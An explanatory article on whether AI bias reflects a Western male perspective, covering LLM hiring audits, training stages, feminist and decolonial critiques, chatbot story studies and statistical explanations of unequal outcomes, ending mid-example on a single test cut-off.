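# AI Bias and the Claim That It Reproduces a Western Male Perspective

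## What the claim says and how an AI system could acquire a point of view

Artificial intelligence systems learn patterns from large collections of text, images or records, and organisations use them to rank job applicants, estimate medical need, recognise faces and answer questions. Some of these systems treat groups of people unequally, which researchers call AI bias or algorithmic bias. Many critics argue that Western men dominate both the material the systems learn from and the teams that build them, so the systems reproduce how those men see the world and discriminate against other people. This thesis has two main rivals. The first is that unequal results are a statistical product of data and design choices and do not reflect anyone's outlook. The second is that the systems do absorb something social, but "Western male thought" is the wrong description of it.

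Recent hiring experiments make the claim hard to accept or reject as a whole. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) asked thirteen large language models, the text-producing systems behind chatbots, whether to call back job applicants whose profiles differed only in having a male or female name. Of the twelve models released since 2024, ten called back women more often and two showed no significant gap. In *AI Advice Reinforces Traditional Gender Roles*, Born, Curhan and Bowles (2026) asked four models what salary to recommend for otherwise matched male and female candidates, and all four suggested more for men. Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, which both studies tested, called back women 0.53 percentage points more often but suggested $1,594 less for them. OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini, also tested in both, had no callback gap but suggested lower pay for women.

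The two teams used different prompts and jobs, so their results are only loosely comparable. However, *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo, 2026) reports the same split within one experiment on older models such as Llama 2 and GPT-3.5. If the models had simply absorbed the preferences of powerful men, we would expect men to come out ahead on both questions. Gerszberg and colleagues wonder whether the models overcompensate where a biased answer would be obvious. Born and colleagues consider another possibility, that the models predict what women and men on average want from a job.

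### Four claims in one

The thesis joins four claims. It needs all of them, and any one can fail while the others hold.

*Composition* is the claim that Western men are over-represented in the training data (the material a system learns patterns from) and in the development teams. Counts of who wrote the web pages, where the photographs come from and who holds the research jobs can settle much of it. Finding a different majority in the data or the workforce would count against the claim. Authorship is a crude measure of perspective, though. Murray-Rust, Giaccardi and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Bias to Positionality* that a body of text carries the positions people voice in it, which may not be the ones they hold.

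*Transmission* is the claim that this make-up shapes what the systems do. The best evidence would be an experiment in which changing only the data or the team changed the output. It would count against the claim if the output stayed the same, or if it changed while the people who wrote the data remained much the same. Gao and colleagues found a hint of the second result. Their one model from 2023, GPT-3.5-turbo, called back men 1.92 percentage points more often than women, and no later model significantly favoured men. The people who write on the internet can hardly have changed much in a year. Gao and colleagues suspect the later stages of training caused the difference, but they did not test this.

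The *outcome* claim is that women and non-Western people end up worse off. Researchers commonly separate allocative harm, where a system withholds an opportunity or a resource, from representational harm, where it demeans or stereotypes a group. Records of who got the job, the loan or the treatment are the strongest evidence of allocative harm, and equal or better results for women would count against the claim. *Can AI Judge You?* (2026), an audit of AI hiring tools, warns that many audits document which groups a model links to which occupations without showing that those links affect decisions. Born and colleagues likewise acknowledge that they measured the advice but not whether anyone followed it. The outcome claim can also be true for reasons unrelated to who built the system.

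*Interpretation* is the claim that the system acquires a perspective, "Western male thought", and not just a set of statistics. It is the hardest to test. A perspective should form a connected pattern across many subjects, survive changes of wording, and resemble the views of Western men more closely than those of women in the same societies. Results that vary from task to task would count against the claim, as would a match with beliefs that men and women share. Born and colleagues had 500 American adults rate job benefits as typical of a breadwinner or of a caregiver, and the ratings correlated closely with the models' advice (−0.71, with the caregiver benefits going to women). This is good evidence that the models reproduce common American expectations about work and family, but it does not isolate men's expectations.

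Murray-Rust and colleagues ask where a language model speaks from. They say companies answer "nowhere", presenting the model as an even-handed instrument. Another answer, which they credit to a writer named Neuman, is "everywhere", because a model contains representations of many social identities and belongs to none. Their own answer is "somewhere". They draw on standpoint theory, the view that social position affects what a person can know, and argue that choices about data, tuning and presentation give a model a position that people can identify and contest. They concede that a model has no lived experience and cannot be held accountable for what it produces. If their argument works, it establishes that a model has a composite position with many contributors, but showing that this position is Western and male takes further evidence.

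### From raw data to a working system

A viewpoint can only get into a system through some decision or some material, and both come in stages.

| Stage | What people decide | How a viewpoint could enter |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting data | Which texts, images or records to keep | Some groups produce more of the material, or a filter removes the way a group speaks |
| Choosing the target | What to predict, and what measurable quantity stands in for it | The stand-in carries earlier human judgements |
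| Training | Which errors matter, and whether one model serves everybody | Designers take the largest group's pattern as the general one |
| Fine-tuning | Which example answers to imitate, and which of two answers is better | Writers and raters reward their own idea of a good answer |
| Written rules | Which principles the system should follow | A few authors settle contested questions of value |
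| Deployment | Who uses the system, for what, under what instructions | Operators and users give the output a new slant or a new meaning |

The remedy depends on the stage at which bias enters the system. *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning* (Suresh and Guttag, 2019) illustrates this with two imaginary engineers. One has built a smile detector that misses more smiles on women's faces. She adds pictures of women until the sexes balance, and the errors fall. The other is training a system to predict which job candidates are suitable, using ratings that people gave to earlier candidates, and the system rates women lower. He also adds more data on women, but this does not help, because the ratings are a proxy, a measurable stand-in for ability, and the new records contain the same human judgement.

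A shortage of pictures is enough to explain the smile detector's failure, without any point of view behind it. The hiring system does pass on its raters' judgement, as the transmission claim requires, but nothing in the example indicates that the raters are Western or male. Modelling choices can add to either problem. *A Framework* listed six sources of harm. Its later version, summarised in *Bias in Automated Speaker Recognition* (2022), has a seventh for choices during learning that widen the gap in accuracy between groups.

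Chat models, which are language models tuned to answer requests in conversation, are trained in more steps than a smile detector. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents in unusual detail how one was built. The Allen Institute for AI, an American research organisation, first trained the model to predict the next piece of text across about 5.9 trillion tokens, which are words or parts of words. A second phase of 100 billion tokens concentrated on mathematics, code and general knowledge. Fine-tuning followed in three parts. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learned to imitate example answers. In preference tuning, it learned from pairs of answers, one marked as better than the other. Reinforcement learning then rewarded it for good answers, many of which a program could check.

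Fine-tuning uses far less text than the first phase, but it can still greatly influence the opinions a model expresses. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) puts the amount at about 45 billion tokens for the Olmo 3 family, less than one per cent of the first phase. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned several small models and stopped at intervals to ask them 550 questions on contested topics. They used another model to classify each answer as supporting, neutral or opposed. On immigration, one set of example conversations raised the probability of a neutral answer from a small Llama 3 model by 0.38, and nearly all of that shift happened in the first tenth of training. A different set raised the probability of a supporting answer by 0.15 and barely changed the probability of a neutral one.

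Preference tuning, which is usually what people mean when they say that human raters shape chatbots, had much less effect. Bhatia and colleagues traced this to the standard data, in which the preferred and rejected answers express nearly the same values. When they built pairs that differed sharply in values, preference tuning did shift the model's values. So, at least in these small models, whoever supplies the example answers probably has more influence than the people who choose between answers. Some example answers are written by other models, and a count of human authors misses their influence. The conversations that produced so much neutrality contained answers from GPT-3.5, and some of Olmo 3's fine-tuning data is also machine-written.

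Bhatia and colleagues did not examine the first phase of training, and Born and colleagues say that their design cannot identify the source of the pay gap. Better tests are possible with some open models. *Represented but misread* (2026) notes that the developers of OLMo 2, OLMo 3 and Apertus released copies saved after each stage of fine-tuning. A researcher can ask every copy the same salary question and see at which stage the gap appears, but commercial developers seldom allow this kind of test.

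Some developers also write down how a model should behave. Anthropic, an American AI company, published a new version of its rules for the Claude models in January 2026. *Claude's constitution* (Askell and Carlsmith) credits Amanda Askell with most of the text and lists a handful of other main contributors, alongside many people inside and outside the company and several Claude models. *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* (Azar, 2026) reports that Anthropic uses the document directly in training, to produce synthetic data and to rank responses. A few people's judgement can therefore shape a model's behaviour quite directly. This influence can counter a Western male perspective as well as reproduce it. According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic's earlier approach included telling the model to choose the least racist or sexist response. The new document explains the reasons for behaving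 in certain ways. Murray-Rust and colleagues note that models do not always comply with such documents.

The operator usually adds a system prompt at deployment, which contains standing instructions that the user does not see. The framing of a request also affects the answer. Murray-Rust and colleagues cite a finding that context accounts for about 90% of the variation in models' answers to a political questionnaire. A perspective that shifts this much with framing would be thin, which is a difficulty for the interpretation claim. In predictive systems, the people who read the output can change its meaning. Suresh and Guttag give the example of a judge who interprets a risk score in a way its designers never expected.

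### Bias, discrimination and the audits that measure them

The word "bias" once meant a slant, as in cloth cut on the diagonal, and statisticians still use it for the gap between an estimate and the true value. In computing, Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum gave it a moral sense in 1996, for systems that "systematically and unfairly discriminate against certain individuals or groups". They distinguished three kinds, which the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science summarises by origin. Preexisting bias comes from social institutions and practices, as in the slanted job ratings. Technical bias comes from technical constraints, and would include a language model's tendency to prefer whichever candidate it reads first, since that tendency has no social content. Emergent bias arises in use, as with the judge and the risk score. The thesis is about preexisting bias, so evidence of the other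 two kinds does little to support it.

All of these definitions treat bias as a departure from some standard, and Murray-Rust and colleagues complain that people who call a system biased often don't state the standard. In 2018 women led 5% of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, and Suresh and Guttag ask whether an image search for chief executives should reflect that figure. Results with 5% women would match the actual share of women in those jobs but fall far short of equal representation. Similarly, a chatbot may well be "Western" relative to the world's population but may not be relative to its own users.

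Researchers often fail to define bias. *Bias is a Math Problem, AI Bias is a Technical Problem* (Ghosh and Wilson, 2025) reviewed 189 papers on AI bias from four leading publication venues over ten years and found no working definition in 155 of them (82%). Of those, 61 offered only examples and 94 only a mathematical measure. Gender was a topic in 151 of the papers reviewed, and Ghosh and Wilson observe that work on gender and occupations often relies on American job data. Research on bias can therefore have a Western slant of its own. A smaller review of work on cross-cultural bias, *On The Conceptualization and Societal Impact of Cross-Cultural Bias* (2025), found a concrete definition in 75% of papers, but a clear moral reason for the choice in only 45%.

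Ghosh and Wilson also distinguish bias from harm. A model that prioritizes older adults for flu vaccines is biased by age, but most people would want that bias.

Discrimination is a narrower idea, which lawyers divide into disparate treatment and disparate impact. Disparate treatment means treating a person differently because of a protected trait such as sex or race. Disparate impact means applying a rule that looks neutral but harms one group more than another, such as marking down every applicant with an employment gap when more women than men have taken time out to raise children. Gao and colleagues say that a screener favouring women fails the test of equal treatment just as one favouring men does. Born and colleagues take the view that accuracy is no defence. Economists call it statistical discrimination when a decision-maker applies a group average to an individual who has revealed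 nothing about herself, even if the average is correct.

Researchers usually detect disparate treatment with a matched-pair audit, which changes only a sign of identity and compares the results. Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan made the method famous in a 2004 paper. They answered job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with invented résumés and found that distinctively White names drew 50% more callbacks than distinctively Black ones. Gao and colleagues gave language models the same kind of test. They paired male and female names on otherwise identical profiles, 48,048 pairs for each model, and required a one-word answer on whether to call the candidate back. The gap depends only on pairs in which the two candidates got different answers. For Llama 3.3 70B, only the woman got a callback in 1,087 pairs and only the man in 834. The difference of 253, divided by 48,048, is the 0.53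 percentage points reported above.

Such audits measure something narrow precisely. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) cautions that a name also conveys education, income and citizenship, and it treats identical output as a baseline for measurement without ruling that every departure from it is unfair. Other quirks can be as large as the effect under study. *Can AI Judge You?* cites an audit of hiring, lending and medical triage in which ties and order preferences rivalled the demographic differences. Because both candidates in a pair have the same career history, a matched-pair audit also cannot detect a rule that penalises the kind of history women more often have, so a model could pass it perfectly and still produce a disparate impact.

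## The feminist and decolonial case for the claim

Many supporters of the thesis start by asking whose knowledge an AI system contains, whereas an audit compares how the system treats two people. They take this question from feminist philosophy of the 1980s, and the philosopher Alison Adam applied it to AI in the 1990s. Decolonial writers, who study how colonial hierarchies outlast colonial rule, have supplied much of the argument that AI's perspective is Western.

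### Reason and the view from nowhere

In *The Man of Reason* (1984), the philosopher Genevieve Lloyd found that Western philosophers since ancient Greece had often defined reason in opposition to things they associated with women, such as the body, emotion and nature, so that becoming rational meant rising above them. Lloyd criticised this ideal of reason, but did not conclude that women reason differently or that logic is valid only for men. Under the ideal, a man who reasons well seems to fulfil his nature, while a woman who does so seems to overcome hers. Researchers who borrowed it could give a machine a masculine slant without any ill will towards women.

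Donna Haraway, a historian of science, attacked the idea that a scientist can observe the world from no position. Critics often call this the "view from nowhere", after a 1986 book by the philosopher Thomas Nagel. Haraway called it the "god trick of seeing everything from nowhere", a phrase Murray-Rust and colleagues quote. She argued instead for situated knowledge, which people gain from a particular position and present as such. When someone admits where she stands, other people can ask what she might have missed, so situated knowledge does not make every opinion equally good. Vendramin's *Is Artificial Intelligence Gender-Free?* adds, drawing on Haraway, that a claim to see from everywhere is just as suspect, because nobody can occupy every social position at once.

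Sandra Harding, another philosopher, drew on these ideas to argue that researchers must examine the background beliefs they share and their own relation to what they study. She called this strong objectivity. Ordinary scientific method, which she said yields only weak objectivity, tests evidence carefully but tends to leave alone the beliefs that everyone in a research community shares. Suppose a hiring team marks down applicants with employment gaps, and everyone on the team has had an unbroken career. The team could check its data many times without asking whether a gap is a good sign of ability, a question that a mother returning to work would probably raise immediately.

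The thesis depends only on the idea that people's positions influence what they notice and take for granted, so that members of a uniform group are likely to miss the same things. Standpoint theorists usually make the further claim that marginal positions give people an advantage in seeing those things.

### Who is S?

Philosophers often analyse knowledge with the formula "S knows that p", where S is a person and p is a statement such as "Paris is in France". S can be anybody, so the analysis leaves out who S is. Adam (1998), in *Artificial Knowing*, argued that AI researchers had built this omission into their machines. She examined two projects, Cyc and Soar, in her chapter on S, *The Knowing Subject in AI*.

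Douglas Lenat, an American computer scientist, began Cyc in 1984 to fix a weakness of expert systems, programs that applied specialists' rules in one narrow field and failed outside it. *Semantic Encyclopedias and Boolean Dreams* (Provo, 2022) gives the example of MYCIN, a medical program that once suggested amniocentesis, a procedure for pregnant women, when diagnosing a male patient, because its rules did not cover who can become pregnant. Lenat's solution was to write down common sense by hand. His staff read encyclopaedia entries and newspaper articles, and typed in the facts and whatever the writer had assumed readers already knew. According to *CYC* (Lenat, 1995), they had entered about a million assertions by 1995, such as that you can usually see people's noses but not their hearts.

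One of Adam's examples from Cyc concerns speeding tickets. *Artificial Knowing Otherwise* (Keyes and Creel, 2022), which reworks her book for the age of machine learning, retells it. Cyc contained the assertion that a driver in mid- or late-twentieth-century America was unlikely to get a ticket for going less than five miles an hour over the speed limit. The builders tagged this as knowledge rather than belief, a lower category that mostly held minority opinions. Adam objected that the chance of a ticket also depends on the driver's race, sex and age and on the type of car. The builders labelled Cyc's contents "TheWorldAsTheBuildersOfCycBelieveItToBe". Adam concluded that "middle-class, male, professional knowledge" informed this world and that Cyc presented it as everybody's.

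The builders limited the rule to one country and one period, and they called such rules "Americana", so they remembered that customs differ between places. But they did not limit it to a particular kind of driver. Haraway and Harding would lead us to expect this pattern, since people tend to allow for the differences they have met and overlook the rest.

Cyc's design partly answered this criticism because, as Lenat explains, each assertion is true only by default and only in certain contexts. One context assumes that the people involved are "more or less healthy, sane, non-babies, and sighted". Engineers could have used a separate context to give different drivers a different speeding rule. But someone has to decide which contexts exist, and the assumptions Lenat lists do not include sex, race or class. Provo reports that Adam suspected Cyc might treat capitalism and Marxism as rival contexts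 but leave out feminist economics, which counts women's unpaid work. Adam was guessing and had not found this in Cyc. Cyc became a private commercial product, and outsiders have had trouble checking what it contains.

In Soar, the male slant came from the sample. The project, founded by Allen Newell, modelled general problem-solving on studies of human volunteers, and Keyes and Creel note that these were all young male undergraduates at the Carnegie Institute of Technology. Adam complained that the developers treated this as irrelevant to their theory. She also objected that Soar modelled intelligence on students working alone on artificial puzzles in a laboratory, although people get much of their knowledge from one another and solve many problems together.

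Cyc could store only statements, not practical skill, which philosophers call "knowing how" as opposed to "knowing that". Adam thought this disadvantaged women in particular, because much of the work that societies have traditionally left to them, such as looking after children, consists of skills that are hard to put into rules.

Cyc is an unusually clear case of transmission, since identifiable people typed their beliefs into the machine. It is less clear that those beliefs were male. Keyes and Creel describe the builders as predominantly white, middle-class male mathematicians, but Lenat says that he and Mary Shepherd started the work together, and he names Karen Pittman and Kathy Burns among the key contributors. If the women on the team accepted the same common sense, it may have been the outlook of American professionals more than of men. Adam could reply that the women had too little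 influence to change it. Soar's all-male sample is a good reason to doubt that its model applies to everyone, but without a comparison group of women, it does not show that women would have solved the puzzles differently.

### From typed facts to learned patterns

Cyc never achieved what Lenat had hoped. Yuxi Liu, quoted in *Obituary for Cyc* (2025), says the project produced about 30 million assertions at a cost of $200 million and calls it a failure. The systems that succeeded learn statistical patterns from data rather than relying on engineers to enter facts by hand.

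Keyes and Creel argue that Adam's question still applies after the change. S is now distributed among the people who write Wikipedia articles, post photographs on Flickr and publish web pages, and those who decide what problem a system should solve. Their example is the search engine, which ranks results on the assumption that most people who type the same words want the same thing. In her 2018 book, the scholar Safiya Noble reported image searches for "business attire" that returned only white men in suits. This could happen without anyone believing that only white men do business, but users were still shown one group's idea of business dress as if it were the general one.

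Keyes and Creel write of "majoritarian or socially dominant groups" taking the place of everyone, but the majority and the dominant group can be different people. Women are about half of humanity and most people live outside the West, so a system that learned what most people think would not have a Western male outlook. The argument that AI has such an outlook works only if dominant groups produced most of the data, or if other people's writing repeats the dominant view.

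*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues, is probably the best-known critique of large language models. It argues that a huge collection of web text need not be diverse, because each stage of producing it leaves some people out. Some have no internet access, some leave websites where users harass them, and some write on sites that developers do not collect. Filters then exclude more. The remaining text over-represents what the paper calls hegemonic viewpoints, meaning those of groups that already hold power. As an example of such filtering, Murray-Rust and colleagues cite C4, a large collection of web text, where a filter meant to remove harmful content also removed African-American English and LGBTQ text.

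Keyes and Creel doubt that collecting more data from neglected groups is enough to remedy bias. Companies responded to complaints about biased face recognition by collecting more diverse faces, which brought more people under surveillance. Keyes and Creel prefer designs that show several views side by side. They discuss a design by the researcher Rodrigo Ochigame that reorders the results of a search for papers on climate change. Nine of the top ten results originally came from North America and Western Europe, and the new ranking draws on at least four regions. Keyes and Creel also propose training methods that let people keep their data on their own devices and choose what the system should learn. They concede that this would not change who produces data or whose knowledge society values.

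Other writers have extended the argument beyond text. In *The Whiteness of AI* (2020), Stephen Cave and Kanta Dihal observed that humanoid robots, virtual assistants, stock images and film characters usually present AI as white. They attributed this partly to a habit in English-speaking countries of associating intelligence, professionalism and power with white people. This is evidence about how people imagine AI. It doesn't show that a system has learned a white person's outlook, though the portrayal may affect how much people trust the system.

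Shakir Mohamed, Marie-Therese Png and William Isaac were more concerned with control. In *Decolonial AI* (2020) they compared parts of the AI industry to colonial rule, for example when companies send low-paid data work to poorer countries or test systems on people with little legal protection. Their argument complicates any count of who makes AI, because if most data labellers live in Kenya but follow instructions from California, we can learn little from their numbers about whose judgement the system reflects.

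Decolonial critics also raise a version of Adam's question about S. *Insidious by Design* (McKenna and Tshuma, 2026) draws on the historian Sabelo Ndlovu-Gatsheni, who describes a division of labour in which African scholars gather raw data and Europeans and North Americans turn it into theory. On this view, adding African text to the training data could leave the division intact, because the concepts that organise the text would still come from elsewhere. The paper also draws on Sabelo Mhlambi, who contrasts the self-contained individual of Western philosophy with Ubuntu, a Southern African tradition in which people become persons through their relations with others. Adam used feminist philosophy to make much the same criticism of Soar.

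### The argument in six premises

These writers differ in emphasis, and not all of them would accept the thesis in its full form. The case that a supporter could build from their work looks like this:

1. People's social positions affect what they notice and what they treat as obvious.
2. AI systems take their content and goals from particular people, including those who write the data, select it, rate answers and design the product.
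3. Western men are over-represented among these people, or have most control over them.
4. Training and design carry these people's outlook into what the system produces.
5. Developers and users treat the product as neutral, so the outlook goes unnoticed.
6. An outlook that passes as neutral leaves women and non-Western people worse off.

The conclusion is that AI systems discriminate because they reproduce the perspective of dominant Western men.

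Premises 2, 3 and 4 are empirical. The second is plainly true. The third adds control to the composition claim, and control is harder to measure than headcount. The fourth is the transmission claim. Vendramin defends an extreme version, that no AI can be more socially just than its creators. This seems too strong, because people can write down principles they fail to live up to and train a model on them.

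The first premise is philosophical in its general form, and few people would deny it. But the thesis depends on a more specific, empirical claim that Western men share an outlook which differs from that of Western women. Critics call this claim essentialist, meaning that it treats a group as if all its members had one fixed nature. Adam was aware of this risk when she proposed a language program based on women's ways of repairing misunderstandings in conversation. She admitted that her model was white, middle-class and Anglo-American and probably would not fit the speech of Jewish New Yorkers.

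Premise 5 is also empirical, since researchers can test how far users trust a system. Premise 6 is partly empirical and partly moral. Researchers can measure who does worse, but they need a standard of fairness to decide whether the difference is unjust. Even if all six premises are true, the causal claim in the conclusion needs separate support. A system could reproduce a Western male perspective and still make most of its harmful errors for another reason, such as a shortage of data.

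### Stories from four chatbots

Much of the evidence that supporters offer for premise 4 is qualitative and comes from interpreting what a system produces. A recent example is a study by McKenna and Tshuma, two South African academics, one white and one black. Between September 2025 and February 2026, they gave the same prompts to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Copilot, mostly in the free versions. They chose twelve names to suggest different races and sexes, and asked for two stories about each. One began with the person getting out of bed and the other with the person collecting a matric certificate, the South African school-leaving qualification. This produced 96 stories, and four questions about economic development produced 16 answers.

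McKenna and Tshuma found that characters with Black African names tended to live in or near townships, the areas to which apartheid confined Black people, and to hope for a way out of hardship. Mthokozisi Sithole straightens his sheets as his grandmother taught him, carries a notebook of business ideas and goals, and whispers encouragement to himself in isiZulu. Schalk, whose name is Afrikaans, has a timetable for registering at university and joining the engineering society. Female characters had rich feelings and close families, while men more often had plans. Fathers were stoic and mothers wept and embraced people, whatever the family's race. In stories about Black men, the father was often dead or missing. The researchers call these patterns insidious because the stories are sympathetic and well written, so few readers would notice anything wrong.

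The patterns are plausible, but the study cannot show how common they are. McKenna and Tshuma present it as exploratory and give no frequencies for the stories. Judging by the total number of stories, they collected one for each combination of name, prompt and chatbot, although a chatbot will usually write a different story if asked again. They also interpreted the stories themselves, knowing which name went with each story.

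The two stories in their main comparison also seem to answer different prompts. Mthokozisi's story opens with him making his bed, so it presumably answers the first prompt. Schalk's timetable begins with a family celebration that night and calls to his teachers the next day, which fits the certificate prompt. Plans for the following year follow more naturally from finishing school than from getting up in the morning. The same mismatch seems to affect their comparison of Schalk with Nompilo Tshuma, a woman whose story centres on a text message from a former lover. That pair also differs in both race and sex, so the comparison cannot separate the effects of race and sex. A fairer test would compare certificate stories only, change one trait at a time and generate many stories for each name.

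The answers about development are easier to assess. McKenna and Tshuma report that, when asked how the developed world differs from the underdeveloped world, none of the chatbots mentioned the Guyanese historian Walter Rodney's 1972 theory that colonial extraction caused underdevelopment. Only one of the 16 answers mentioned *Dead Aid*, a critique of foreign aid by the Zambian economist Dambisa Moyo. The chatbots relied on ideas close to those of the World Bank and often began with a caveat about the word "underdeveloped" before using it. This is reasonable evidence of a Western institutional slant. It would be stronger if McKenna and Tshuma had reported how often the answers named European or American theorists, because a short answer to a general question may name nobody. The answers offer little evidence of a male perspective, except that some recommended including women mainly to improve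 economic results.

It is also unclear what result would have counted against their interpretation. They fault the chatbots for defining African characters through family and community, yet the Ubuntu philosophy they defend also defines people through their relations with others. They argue that the chatbots portray communal life from an individualist perspective, as either deficient or charming. That may be right, but if Mthokozisi had planned his career alone, a critic could have called that Western individualism too.

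### Somewhere or everywhere

Murray-Rust and colleagues, writing in November 2026, think the word "bias" is part of the problem because it needs a standard to measure against. The law can supply one when a system decides who gets a loan. When somebody asks a chat model for a story or life advice, there is often no decision to audit and no agreed correct answer. They would therefore replace "bias" with "positionality", the position from which someone speaks. Their example is websites that require users to give their real names. There is no universal standard for what a real name is, so asking who decided, what they assumed and whether users can challenge it is more useful than asking whether the rule is biased.

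They recommend distinguishing the position of a model's creators, the position the creators intend it to have, and the position it takes in use. This helps correct the thesis, which can assume that a model takes its creators' position in use. They also notice that companies' statements about the people behind a model tend to cover those with little power, such as the workers who label data, and not the companies themselves.

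Standpoint theorists have long asked why listeners give marginalised people less credit than they deserve, and Murray-Rust and colleagues ask why users give language models more. They point to the apparent objectivity of machines, the conversational format, the standing of the companies and the whiteness that Cave and Dihal described. They raise the objection that their approach takes a concept marginalised people developed for themselves and applies it to corporate products, and reply that they use the concept to criticise those products.

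Under positionality, every model has a position, so a critic no longer has to say what an unbiased chat model would be like. But this also means that having a position is not a fault. Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster, has built language models from text that its community governs, and Murray-Rust and colleagues cite them as models with a deliberate viewpoint. A critic who objects to a Western male position but not to a Māori one needs a further argument about power or harm, which again requires a standard for judging models.

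The "view from everywhere" that Murray-Rust and colleagues reject comes from Neuman's *Justice After Identity* (2026), published a month before their paper. Neuman starts from John Rawls, the American philosopher who asked people to choose the principles of a just society without knowing their own class, race, sex or talents. Critics object that nobody can forget these things, and that people who try may treat their own circumstances as normal. Neuman suggests that a language model, which pays no taxes and has no job to lose, could approach impartiality from the opposite direction, by accumulating descriptions of identities instead of setting identities aside.

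Murray-Rust and colleagues reply that, because every model depends on choices of data and tuning, this "everywhere" is "a *somewhere* that has forgotten its address". Neuman had already conceded much of this. He says that affluent and well-connected people produce more of the surviving text, that outsiders often write the descriptions of marginalised groups, and that a model's only source on suffering is text. He also warns that a government that consulted a model instead of the people affected would be practising "technocratic ventriloquism".

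The remaining disagreement is partly testable, and Neuman presents his idea as a hypothesis. He lists four reasons why a model's moral judgements might look impartial. The model might apply principles consistently regardless of who is involved, or produce a rough average of the opinions in its data. It might repeat the views of educated, English-speaking professional institutions. Or fine-tuning might have rewarded it for sounding inclusive. The third comes closest to the thesis, but he means legal, academic and journalistic institutions, and women work in all of them.

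To tell these apart, Neuman proposes asking a model to divide resources among invented groups, the Orins, Belans and Taves, with stated incomes, health and risks, and then repeating the question with familiar labels such as Black, white, male and female. If the answers change when only the labels do, the model is responding to learned associations rather than the facts. Running the test before and after fine-tuning would help locate the source.

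## The statistical account of unequal results

Many computer scientists and economists explain unequal results without referring to anyone's outlook. They argue that a system with flawed records or a flawed target will treat groups unequally, whoever built it.

*Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2019) gives the economists' version. It distinguishes two programs that people tend to treat as one. A "trainer" uses records of past workers to find which details are associated with good performance. It produces a "screener", which scores new applicants. People write the trainer and choose its records, but they don't usually decide how much each detail counts. If left-handed police officers have done as well as right-handed ones, the screener will ignore handedness, whatever the programmers think of left-handed people. Kleinberg and colleagues conclude that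 the algorithm has no "ulterior motives", and that any disparity must come from the outcome it predicts, the information it gets, the training procedure, or differences between groups that arose elsewhere, such as in unequal schools.

### Too few examples and too little information

About 45% of the pictures in ImageNet, a collection widely used to train image-recognition systems, came from the United States, and about 3% came from China and India together. Suresh and Guttag cite a finding that a system trained on ImageNet was worse at recognising a "bridegroom" in pictures from Pakistan or India than in Western ones. More pictures of South Asian weddings would probably fix this. But a system trained on a proportional sample can still do worse on a small group, because a group that makes up 5% of the population also makes up 5% of the sample, which may be too few examples to learn from.

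*Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?* (Chen, Johansson and Sontag, 2018) divides each group's average error into three parts. Variance comes from which examples happened to end up in the training data, and it is the only part that more examples reduce. Bias, in the narrow statistical sense, comes from a model too simple to fit the group, and a more flexible model reduces it. Noise is the variation in outcomes that the recorded information cannot predict, so developers have to record new kinds of information to reduce it.

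Kleinberg and colleagues give an example that fits the last case. An employer records which high school applicants attended but not how well they did there. Minority students in the United States go to worse schools on average, so the best of them look the same on paper as their weakest classmates. Recording grades would help the employer tell them apart, but collecting the same data on ten times as many applicants would not. Developers can often tell which problem they have by plotting each group's error as the sample grows. The error gradually levels off, and if it levels off at a higher rate for one group, collecting more of the same data won't close the gap.

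### Records of past prejudice

Chen and colleagues do not address bad labels, where labels are the answers attached to the training examples. Suresh and Guttag's imaginary hiring engineer had this problem because his labels were other people's ratings. *Bias In, Bias Out?* (Rambachan and Roth, 2019) shows that the slogan critics often use for the problem, "bias in, bias out", holds only for some labels.

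Suppose that managers prejudiced against Black applicants hire them only if they are exceptionally impressive at interview, and that nobody records the interviews. A system trained to predict whether the managers would hire someone learns to reject Black applicants, and the more prejudiced the managers were, the more it does so. If developers instead train the system to predict the job performance of the people who were hired, more prejudice raises its ratings of Black applicants. The Black employees in the data had to impress more at interview, so they perform better, relative to white employees with the same paper qualifications, than they would have if the managers had been fair. Rambachan and Roth call this bias reversal. They prove it for police searches, where officers who search Black pedestrians on weak grounds find contraband less often, so a system trained on the results predicts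 a lower risk for Black pedestrians.

The remedy is to predict a measured outcome instead of a human judgment. But the proof assumes that the outcome is recorded fairly, which is doubtful if the same managers write the performance reviews. It also doesn't hold if developers count everyone the managers rejected as a failure. Bias reversal is still a problem for the thesis, because two systems built from one prejudiced firm's records could be biased in opposite directions, depending on whether developers trained them to predict the managers' decisions or the measured outcomes.

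A proxy can distort results even when nobody has judged anyone. Kleinberg and colleagues imagine a data-entry firm that measures output by hours at work. If women work shorter hours because of duties at home, the system will rate men higher, even if the women enter as much data. Suresh and Guttag point out that doctors more often miss women's illnesses when pain is a symptom, so "diagnosed with a condition" is a biased proxy for having it. The best-known real case is a health-care score that used spending as a proxy for medical need.

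The data-entry firm could count the data entered. Where no direct measure exists, Kleinberg and colleagues suggest giving the system data on people's race, which may seem backwards. If teachers write weaker letters for Black students than they deserve, the system needs data on race to learn that these students get better college grades than their letters suggest, and to adjust for it. They note that discrimination law often discourages using race in this way.

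### One cut-off for two groups

*Big Data, Data Science, and Civil Rights* (2017) notes that systems can also do worse for minorities when the training data is flawless, because minorities may not follow the majority's patterns. Chouldechova and Roth (2018), in *The Frontiers of Fairness in Machine Learning*, illustrate this with the SAT, an American college entrance exam. In their example, students from the majority hire tutors, take the exam several times and report their best score, while students from the minority do not. The same score then means different things in the two groups. A system that ignores group membership and minimises total error will fit the majority, because that group is larger.

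This example uses invented numbers to illustrate the effect. In each of two groups, test scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100, so each one-point range contains 1% of the group. Group A makes up 90% of people, and its members are qualified for a job if they score 60 or more. Group B makes up the other 10%, and its members are qualified if they score 40 or more, perhaps because a lack of tutoring lowered their scores. The employer sets a single cut-off, t, for both groups and accepts everyone who reaches it.

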